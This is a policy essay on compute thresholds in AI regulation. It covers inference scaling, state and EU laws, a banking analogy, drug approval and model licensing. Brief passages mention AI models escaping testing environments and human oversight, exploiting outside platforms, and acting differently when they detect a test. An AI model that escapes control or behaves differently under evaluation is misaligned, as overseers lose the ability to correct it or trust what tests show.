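A model's training compute is fixed once its developer stops training it, but users can keep getting more out of the model by paying for more tokens or connecting it to tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model access to files, tools and databases. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) checked the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the Biden order, along with Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attached any duty to inference.

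Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4. Both figures fit an earlier estimate that developers can cut training compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

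A model could therefore fall below the EU's threshold and still match one above it if its users paid for the extra tokens. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimates behind that median vary enormously, but even a much slower fall would make a 14-fold increase in tokens affordable fairly soon.

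This substitution has limits. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. OpenAI's two open models of 2025 are a useful comparison because the company released them on the same day. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token.

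These results count against the largest estimates of how much training inference can replace. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Ruiloba Portilla's comparison supports only a tenfold one. His study came from a fellowship at MIRI, which wants an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and so has an interest in compute thresholds remaining useful. But he also reports evidence against their usefulness: the number of tokens a model can use before it stops improving has generally grown, and cheap inference makes it easier to produce high-quality training data for the next model.

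A tenfold reduction in compute equals the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. Small models benefited most on easier tasks, where they could catch up by making more attempts, while large models kept their advantage on long, difficult ones. A threshold is therefore more likely to miss a model that can help with a short, well-defined step of an attack than one that can carry out the whole attack by itself.

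### The Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said some of the models were well below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish also confirmed that the total includes post-training, which California counts too.

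The disclosure surprised outsiders. Four days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, had put the early versions of Claude Opus 4 at about 3 × 10^26. In a reply to backslashN, he accepted that some Opus models were below 10^26, which would make his earlier guess at least three times too high. A state official who had relied on such estimates would have expected California's law to apply to models it does not cover.

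Anthropic did not list the models, so which ones exceed 10^26 can only be inferred. Nesov notes that the word "most" means Fable and Mythos, the company's most powerful line, could be above 10^26, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below it, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are guesses based on prices, hardware and published loss curves. He also notes that the disclosure does not specify the number format of the operations, so his comparison with earlier estimates is approximate.

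The legal effect of a model falling below 10^26 operations depends on whether its developer has trained at least one model above that threshold. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under California law and must publish a safety framework and follow it. But the state's transparency report requirement and incident definitions cover only frontier models, which excludes models below 10^26. Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without the report that the law requires for Fable, and it would not have to report a critical safety incident if that model escaped its control and injured someone. It may choose to do both anyway.

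A company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the three state laws, even if it trains one with 8 × 10^25 operations that surpasses the best Claude models below the threshold and earns $10 billion a year from it. That model's training compute would be eight times the EU threshold.

McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

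Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these figures, since they support its claim to be unusually efficient and its case for changing the law. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and he acknowledged that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Nobody outside the company has checked the count. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers, but it can't see how much compute they use, and the disclosure doesn't include those figures.

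### Hooker's critique and the replies to it

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024, before most of this evidence existed, that compute thresholds were shortsighted. As Ansari summarizes her argument, the thresholds rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support, and they do not account for improvements at inference. Hooker also argued that risk does not always rise with compute.

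Later results have largely supported her on these points. The relationship is not stable if a year of better methods improves models as much as a sixfold increase in compute. o3's lead over the much larger GPT-4.5 also suggests that capability does not always rise with model size. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that lead equals about three quarters of a year's progress at the frontier. The small reasoning model o1-mini, released several months before GPT-4.5, also scored higher than it did, at 2.16 to 2.09, although a gap that small may be noise.

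Defenders of thresholds reply that nobody should expect a first filter to measure danger. Heim and Koessler had already said that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other metrics. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, sees a role for compute in identifying which models deserve scrutiny. But later tests can't catch a dangerous model that the filter leaves out. The Claude disclosure describes models that advanced the frontier but were still below 10^26, so a filter set at that figure would have missed them. The defenders' reply therefore supports using compute to select models for testing, but does little to justify the figure in the state laws.

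It also fits some laws better than others. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate models that the filter missed, but California has no equivalent power. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those recommendations could close part of the gap, but they are not yet law.

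Another reply is that the most capable models at any given time still tend to use a lot of compute, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, more training compute brought higher scores at every level of inference, and if Nesov's guesses are correct, Anthropic's strongest models are above 10^26. McCandlish agrees that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. Scale-dependent improvements also support this reply, because they give the companies with the largest training runs an additional advantage.

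But this claim is about how models rank against each other, while the laws use an absolute number. The largest training runs of 2028 may well produce that year's strongest models even if 10^26 operations does not separate dangerous models from safe ones. Nesov offers a rough calculation for Fable 5.0. If Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it, and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer with those methods could now build an equally capable model with 10^26, right at the threshold, less than a year after the original. The reply also depends on every leading company having at least one very large run, but an efficient newcomer could be near the frontier with a smaller one.

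The last defense of a fixed threshold is that a capability matters most when it is new. For example, by the time a model below the threshold can find serious software flaws, larger models will have found many of them and companies will have had time to fix them. On this view, a fixed threshold can safely exempt smaller models with older capabilities because society has adapted to those capabilities.

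How far this holds depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, so 15 months might be enough if its customers install the update. Advice on making a pathogen would still be dangerous after 15 months, and new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders may take years to reach everyone. Meanwhile, more people can afford to train the model, because the final run needs less compute and chips get cheaper. CNAS, a Washington think tank, earlier projected that these two effects together would cut the cost about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year.

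The argument also assumes that officials first see each dangerous capability in a model that the law covers, which gives defenders a head start. If a frontier-advancing model falls below the threshold, defenders may get no official warning. Defenses also did not look well adapted in 2026. The Governor of California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This evidence is indirect because it concerns current models, not later models that match older ones with less compute. But if defenders were still struggling with current models in November 2026, they would need to catch up by about March 2028. By then, at the sixfold rate, a developer could build the equivalent of a 10^26 model while staying below even the EU's threshold.

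## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

A legislature has reasons both to raise a compute threshold over time and to lower it. Companies train larger models each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. But training methods also improve, so a dangerous ability takes less and less compute to produce.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The compute needed for a given capability falls perhaps sixfold a year. Suppose this year's largest training runs use 10^26 operations, and that this is also the least compute that can produce a model able to break into well-defended networks. A year later, the largest runs use 5 × 10^26 operations, and the dangerous ability takes only 1.7 × 10^25. After two years, the largest runs use 2.5 × 10^27 operations, about 900 times the 2.8 × 10^24 that the ability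 then requires.

No single number can follow both trends. Raising the threshold with the largest runs keeps the list of covered models short but exempts a growing range of models that have the ability. Lowering it to follow the ability covers all of those models, along with many harmless ones whose developers used older methods. Lawmakers therefore need the higher number if they want to watch the leading companies and the lower one if they want to catch a particular danger. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to decide what outcome it wanted before choosing a threshold, and to make it possible to replace the metric as well as the number. Existing laws give little guidance on this because, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, point out in *Beyond FLOPs*, the EU and the United States chose different figures without explaining either.

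A law can avoid part of the dilemma by using two thresholds. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, requires investors to report certain deals that involve systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, and prohibits certain deals above 10^25. A law on frontier models could similarly require notice at a low threshold and evaluation at a higher one. How low each threshold can be depends on how many models would exceed it and how much work each model would create for the regulator.

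### How many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% ranges). It projects the total compute developers will use for training, divides it between large and small models according to past patterns, and counts the models above each threshold. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

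Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run of each year and estimates how many other models come close to it. Its median projection was that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion.

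The number of models already above each threshold is uncertain too. Epoch AI's latest list, which ends around mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Only two have estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate at all. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. In a check on models of known size, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

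Evidence since the forecasts suggests that the higher projections for 10^26 operations are too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue that trend, but it broke the pattern. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But spending has not slowed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money presumably went to serving customers and running experiments.

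To see what the forecasts mean for a regulator, suppose it has three evaluation teams, each working on one model at a time. The table subtracts the models already on Epoch AI's list from Kumar and Manning's forecast totals and spreads the remainder evenly over the three and a half years to the end of 2028. The last row uses their median forecast for a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, so its narrow range is not comparable with the 90% ranges above it.

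| Threshold | New models per year | Weeks available per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 20 to 78 | 8 down to 2 |
| 10^26 | 12 to 42 | 13 down to 4 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 14 to 16 | 11 down to 10 |

Two weeks is enough to run benchmarks, but hardly enough to recruit novices and test whether a model helps them through a simulated attack. The teams would have even less time per model in 2028, because the number of new models rises each year. They would also have more to do if the law made them review each version of a model. Epoch AI's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, R1, as one model, whereas California requires a new transparency report for every substantially modified version.

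Notices take much less work than evaluations. An official who spent a full day on each one could handle a year's notices in under four months, even if there were 78. The forecasts are therefore a good argument against having a small staff evaluate every model above 10^25 FLOP, but a weak one against requiring developers to report those models.

### Alternatives to a fixed figure

The choice of design matters most for developers that are unusual in some way. Consider four invented companies in a year when the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, about Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4:

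| Company | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | Dangerous cyber ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Efficient lab | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | None | $600 million | Yes |
| Follower | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $300 million | No |

An ideal rule would impose its full duties on the first three and exempt the follower. The next table shows what seven possible rules would do and whether a developer could tell before training that the full duties would apply.

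| Rule | Giant | Efficient lab | Start-up | Follower | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Covered | Exempt | Yes |
| Fixed at 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest recent run | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Only if the authority announces the figure first |
| 10^26, cut sixfold after a year | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
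| 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed | Exempt | Yes |
| $1 billion in research spending and one model above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Exempt | Usually |
| 10^25, then a capability test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Tests only | No, only that it must test |

The main advantage of a fixed figure is that developers can plan around it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds but still want clear criteria, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law covered them. However, a fixed figure also gives developers a reason to stop training just short of it, and the two lawyers worry that this could lead to the release of more error-prone models. A fixed figure can also miss models with known weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell outside California's law,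 although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

**A relative threshold** does best in the table, but only for that year. If the largest run grows fivefold, a tenth of it becomes 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The efficient lab and the start-up would then fall below the threshold, even if they used the same compute as before to train much more dangerous models. One company's decision can also change everyone else's duties. If the giant trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and the law would no longer cover its rivals, although their models had become no safer. The authority would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. It could make the rule predictable by publishing a figure each January, based on confidential reports from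 the previous year.

A relative threshold may not keep the workload steady either. Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16 models a year depends on how many companies can afford to compete near the frontier. Epoch AI's scenarios for a similar count in 2030 range from 3 to 56, with a median of 11.

**Scheduled indexing** changes the threshold by a set proportion each year, so a developer planning a training run can look up the figure that will apply. The rate is hard to choose. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. On a schedule based on that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 2.1 × 10^25 after three years. On a schedule based on sixfold yearly gains, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^23, about 45 times lower. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23, so the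 faster schedule could bring hundreds of models under the law. If legislators chose it and the slower estimate turned out to be right, most of those models would be well below the capability the law was meant to cover.

An authority could instead use test results to update the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which governments could halt training, and suggests adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If the first model to reach that level used 10^26 operations and a later one used 3 × 10^25, the authority would lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25, or somewhat further to allow for imprecise tests. This would follow the evidence better than a schedule, but it depends on timely disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure about its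 2026 models came only in December, after it had released them. Developers would also have trouble planning, since a competitor's breakthrough could lower the threshold while they were training.

Adding a financial condition to a compute threshold can only shorten the list of covered companies. California's $500 million revenue condition spares the start-up from the heavier duties, but no revenue figure could bring in the efficient lab, because its model is below 10^26 operations. The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 combined its compute threshold with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26, so the effective threshold would rise as chips became cheaper. The same version also covered models distilled from a model above the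 threshold, which would have included some small but capable ones. New York replaced this text in March 2026, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill used the same three criteria.

**Regulating the company** means looking at everything the developer does, not just one training run. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, takes this approach. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model above 10^25. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

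Such a rule is harder to escape through better training methods, because a leading company that finds a more efficient method tends to spend the savings on more research. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year even though most of its recent models are below 10^26. The rule would miss a small company with one very dangerous model, such as the start-up in the table, and anyone who stole a model's weights. A company can usually forecast its spending, so it would know whether the rule applied before most training runs. But there would be the same pressure to raise a fixed dollar threshold as a compute threshold. A company whose research spending grew from $100 million at fourfold a year would pass $1 billion in about 20 months.

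**A capability test above a low compute threshold** is slightly worse than the ideal result in the table because the follower has to pay for tests, but it should keep working for longer than the relative threshold. Its main drawback for developers is that they can't be sure of their duties until they have trained the model. The compute threshold would still have to fall over time, but after each cut harmless developers would only have to pay for the tests.

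### Who can change the figure

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted by the AI Act. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this procedure as a model for quick updates because it does not require Parliament to pass a new law. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. With drafting and consultation, a revision might take six months to a year. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it need not rely on compute alone. The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026.

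The Biden order allowed faster updates. Its thresholds were temporary, and the Commerce Department could replace them with new technical conditions without going to Congress. The same flexibility meant a new president could revoke the whole system in a day.

California's legislature considered giving the state's Attorney General power to adjust which developers SB 53 covered. It removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year "whether and how to update" the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

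Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes the standard the department must apply, which is that the definitions should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

The department cannot change the figure itself. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so a bill based on the first recommendations would probably apply from January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. By then, the compute needed for a given capability might have fallen more than sixfold. New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so if California alone moved to 10^25, a developer could have duties for a model in California but not in New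 York or Illinois.

Slow procedures have a purpose, because lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 can bring in companies that legislators never meant to regulate. Those companies have a fair claim to a public vote on the change. That argument is weaker when companies only have to file a short notice than when they need an audit or a license. A legislature could let an agency move the reporting threshold within set limits, say between 10^24 and 10^26, and keep control of the heavier duties.

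No state had changed its figure by early December 2026, but the main proposals were to lower it. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, when it also asked for government power to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). In October, David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that used the 10^25 figure and that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

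Sacks has a point about cost, since the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which many start-ups can afford. Adding a revenue or spending condition would answer most of this objection, at least until the start-ups grew. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

SB 27 would allow much faster changes. According to Focal News, California's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the bill's caps on research computing every quarter. These caps limit what covered companies may do and are separate from the threshold that decides which companies are covered. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill, but in *RTFB* (2026) he says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

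### The $50 billion threshold for banks

The United States has already had a long dispute over a fixed threshold in bank regulation. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, a figure that Congress did not index. The standards included liquidity rules, plans for an orderly failure, and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Congress used size as a rough measure of the damage a bank's failure could do, much as AI laws use compute as a rough measure of capability.

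Regulators as well as banks complained that the threshold was too low. In 2014, Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on regulation, suggested raising it to $100 billion. Barney Frank, one of the act's two main authors, also came to believe that $50 billion was too low. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate to raise the threshold, which his bank was approaching with about $40 billion in assets.

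Congress raised the figure to $250 billion in May 2018. Consumer prices had risen by about 15% since 2010, so indexing the threshold to inflation would have raised it to only about $58 billion. The number of banks automatically subject to the stricter standards fell from about 38 to about 12. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep applying the stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets where it saw a need. In 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories based on size and other signs of risk, such as short-term funding, and gave most banks in that range lighter requirements.

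Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion in assets in 2017. Its assets then tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It entered the lightest of the four categories in 2021, but because of transition periods, its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. State AI laws have a similar delay because they use the previous calendar year's revenue to identify large developers.

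The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers for failing to control basic risks and supervisors for acting too slowly. It also found that the 2019 rules and a less assertive supervisory policy had weakened oversight. It estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the earlier liquidity requirement in December 2022. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats proposed repealing the 2018 changes.

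Defenders of the higher threshold replied that Congress had left the Federal Reserve free to be stricter. Stress tests at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, but Silicon Valley Bank lost money because rates rose. An earlier test might therefore not have exposed the problem. Supervisors already knew of many weaknesses, and 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed. Frank, who had joined the board of Signature Bank, denied that the 2018 change had caused that bank to fail two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

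The defenders are right that a $50 billion threshold would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank by itself, since supervisors failed to act on problems they had already found. But the liquidity estimate suggests supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on under the old rules months before the failure. In July 2023, regulators proposed stricter capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. They never adopted that version, and Congress did not restore the $50 billion threshold.

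## How pre-approval licensing would work

The $50 billion threshold only affected how closely the Federal Reserve supervised a bank. Every American bank needs a charter from a state or federal authority before it can open and take deposits. A charter is a pre-approval license that covers a company. Approval of a new medicine covers one product, so a company that already sells twenty medicines must still apply for the twenty-first.

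Most proposals for AI would license each model separately, as regulators do with medicines. Licensing companies instead would take less work, but an authority that approved a company in January would have no say over a much more capable model the company finished in November.

### The terms of a license

Suppose a law requires a license for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26. The law could require the developer to get permission at any of three points.

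| Permission needed before | Evidence the developer could file | Harm that could come first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training plan, security measures, tests of earlier and smaller models | None from this model |
| Internal use | Tests of early versions | Theft of the weights during training |
| Release | Full capability tests, tests of safeguards, experience from internal use | Theft, escape during internal use, misuse by staff |

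The earlier the license, the more harm it could prevent and the less evidence the authority would have.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants oversight to start early. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes a Senate bill that would make developers of advanced models take part in federal testing, but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The groups cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight.

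The authority also needs a standard for granting the license. A procedural standard is the easiest to apply. It requires the developer to run specified tests, file the results and follow its own safety framework, but a dangerous model could meet it. A substantive standard limits the danger. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim that an aircraft meets this limit by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and backup systems.

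Nobody can do this for a language model, so its developer would have to rely largely on testing the whole system. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that fits this result at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, p is about 3/n. To show that a model fails catastrophically in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure. If each test were a long agent task costing $500, as in the earlier example based on AISI's study, the total would be $1.5 billion. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely, which is hard to ensure for a general-purpose product.

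With a more attainable standard, the evidence will often be inconclusive, and the outcome will then depend on who bears the burden of proof, as it does with a capability threshold. The earlier trial with 40 novices in each group could not show whether the model raised their success rate by more than 10 percentage points. If the licensing rules put the burden on the developer, that model would not be released.

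A developer with a harmless model could avoid this result by paying for a larger trial. If the model gave no help, a trial with about 140 novices in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 10 points or more.

The law must also set a deadline for the authority's decision and specify whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. American drug law has used both rules.

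### Approval of new medicines

In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to file evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the application normally took effect automatically.

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days of the application. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time the company refiled. Before the company could satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has needed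 the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, and has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe.

Some thalidomide entered the United States despite Kelsey's resistance. The company had already sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use, and the FDA later traced 17 cases of birth defects in the country to the drug. A license that covered only the release of an AI model would leave a similar gap if the developer could give thousands of outside testers early access.

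The modern process controls experiments too, but with a different default from sales:

| Stage | What the company does | If the FDA does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Application to test on people | Files animal data, manufacturing details and a trial plan | Trials may start after 30 days |
| Phase 1 | Studies safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people | Trial continues |
| Phase 2 | Studies effects and side effects in up to several hundred patients | Trial continues |
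| Phase 3 | Tests the drug in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients | Trial continues |
| Application to sell | Files all the results | The company may not sell the drug |

The FDA can halt a trial at any stage. Once the company applies to sell the drug, the agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For most new drugs, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six for drugs that would significantly improve treatment. If the agency misses its target, the company has to keep waiting. Producing the evidence in trials usually takes much longer than the review. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 eventually win approval.

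If the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can correct them and resubmit the application, or ask for a hearing. After approval, the rules for changing the product depend on the risk. The company needs the FDA's consent before making a major manufacturing change, must notify the FDA of a moderate one, and can report a minor one in its annual report.

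Revoking a license is harder than refusing one. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on preliminary evidence. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit. FDA officials proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed approved until April 2023. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, but secretaries have hardly ever used this power.

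### Errors in both directions

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold up a useful one. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trials before approval had been too small and too short to settle whether it did. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

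Harm from delay is harder to count, because nobody knows which patients an unavailable drug would have saved. Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, which reduce deaths after heart attacks. When the agency approved one for this purpose in 1981, it expected the drug to save at least 7,000 lives a year. European doctors had used similar drugs for years, so critics concluded that the wait had killed tens of thousands of Americans. But practolol, the first drug they cite, turned out to damage patients' eyes, and the strongest trial of the drug the FDA approved was not published until 1981. During some of the delay, researchers were still finding out which drug was safe.

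Congress sped up drug reviews in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access to new drugs, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. That suggests the earlier system had been too slow. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their analysis. Adding reviewers may therefore be a better way to shorten a queue than tightening deadlines.

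### Where AI differs from medicine

The FDA can compare a drug's effect on a particular disease with a placebo's. It approves the drug for stated uses, even if doctors may later prescribe it for others. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and there is no settled test of whether such a model is safe. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

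An AI license would therefore have to use a weaker standard than drug approval, or leave more to the authority's judgment. The authority could reasonably require particular tests and safeguards, but approval would mean only that the model had met those requirements, without evidence from experience that such tests predict safety.

Models also change much faster than drugs. Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in about a year. If each version needed a ten-month review, the authority would often finish reviewing a model after the developer had replaced it. Developers can make small changes to prompts, tools or safeguards far more often.

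Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device that contains AI together with a plan for changing it later. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results it must get. It can then update the device within those limits without applying again. An AI license could similarly allow routine updates but require a new application if a model's score on a cyber test rose by a set amount. This works best when a developer can predict the effect of a change, which is often impossible for large training runs.

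### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Licensing became a serious idea in Congress in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's before companies released models widely. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a general licensing system and argued for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk.

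Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal two months later. They distinguished a license to release a model widely from a license to develop one, and compared both with the permissions required in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They valued licenses because a license gives the authority a chance to prevent a violation, whereas fines usually come after one.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a short framework for legislation. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep their licenses, companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The framework had no compute threshold, so it was unclear how many companies would need to apply.

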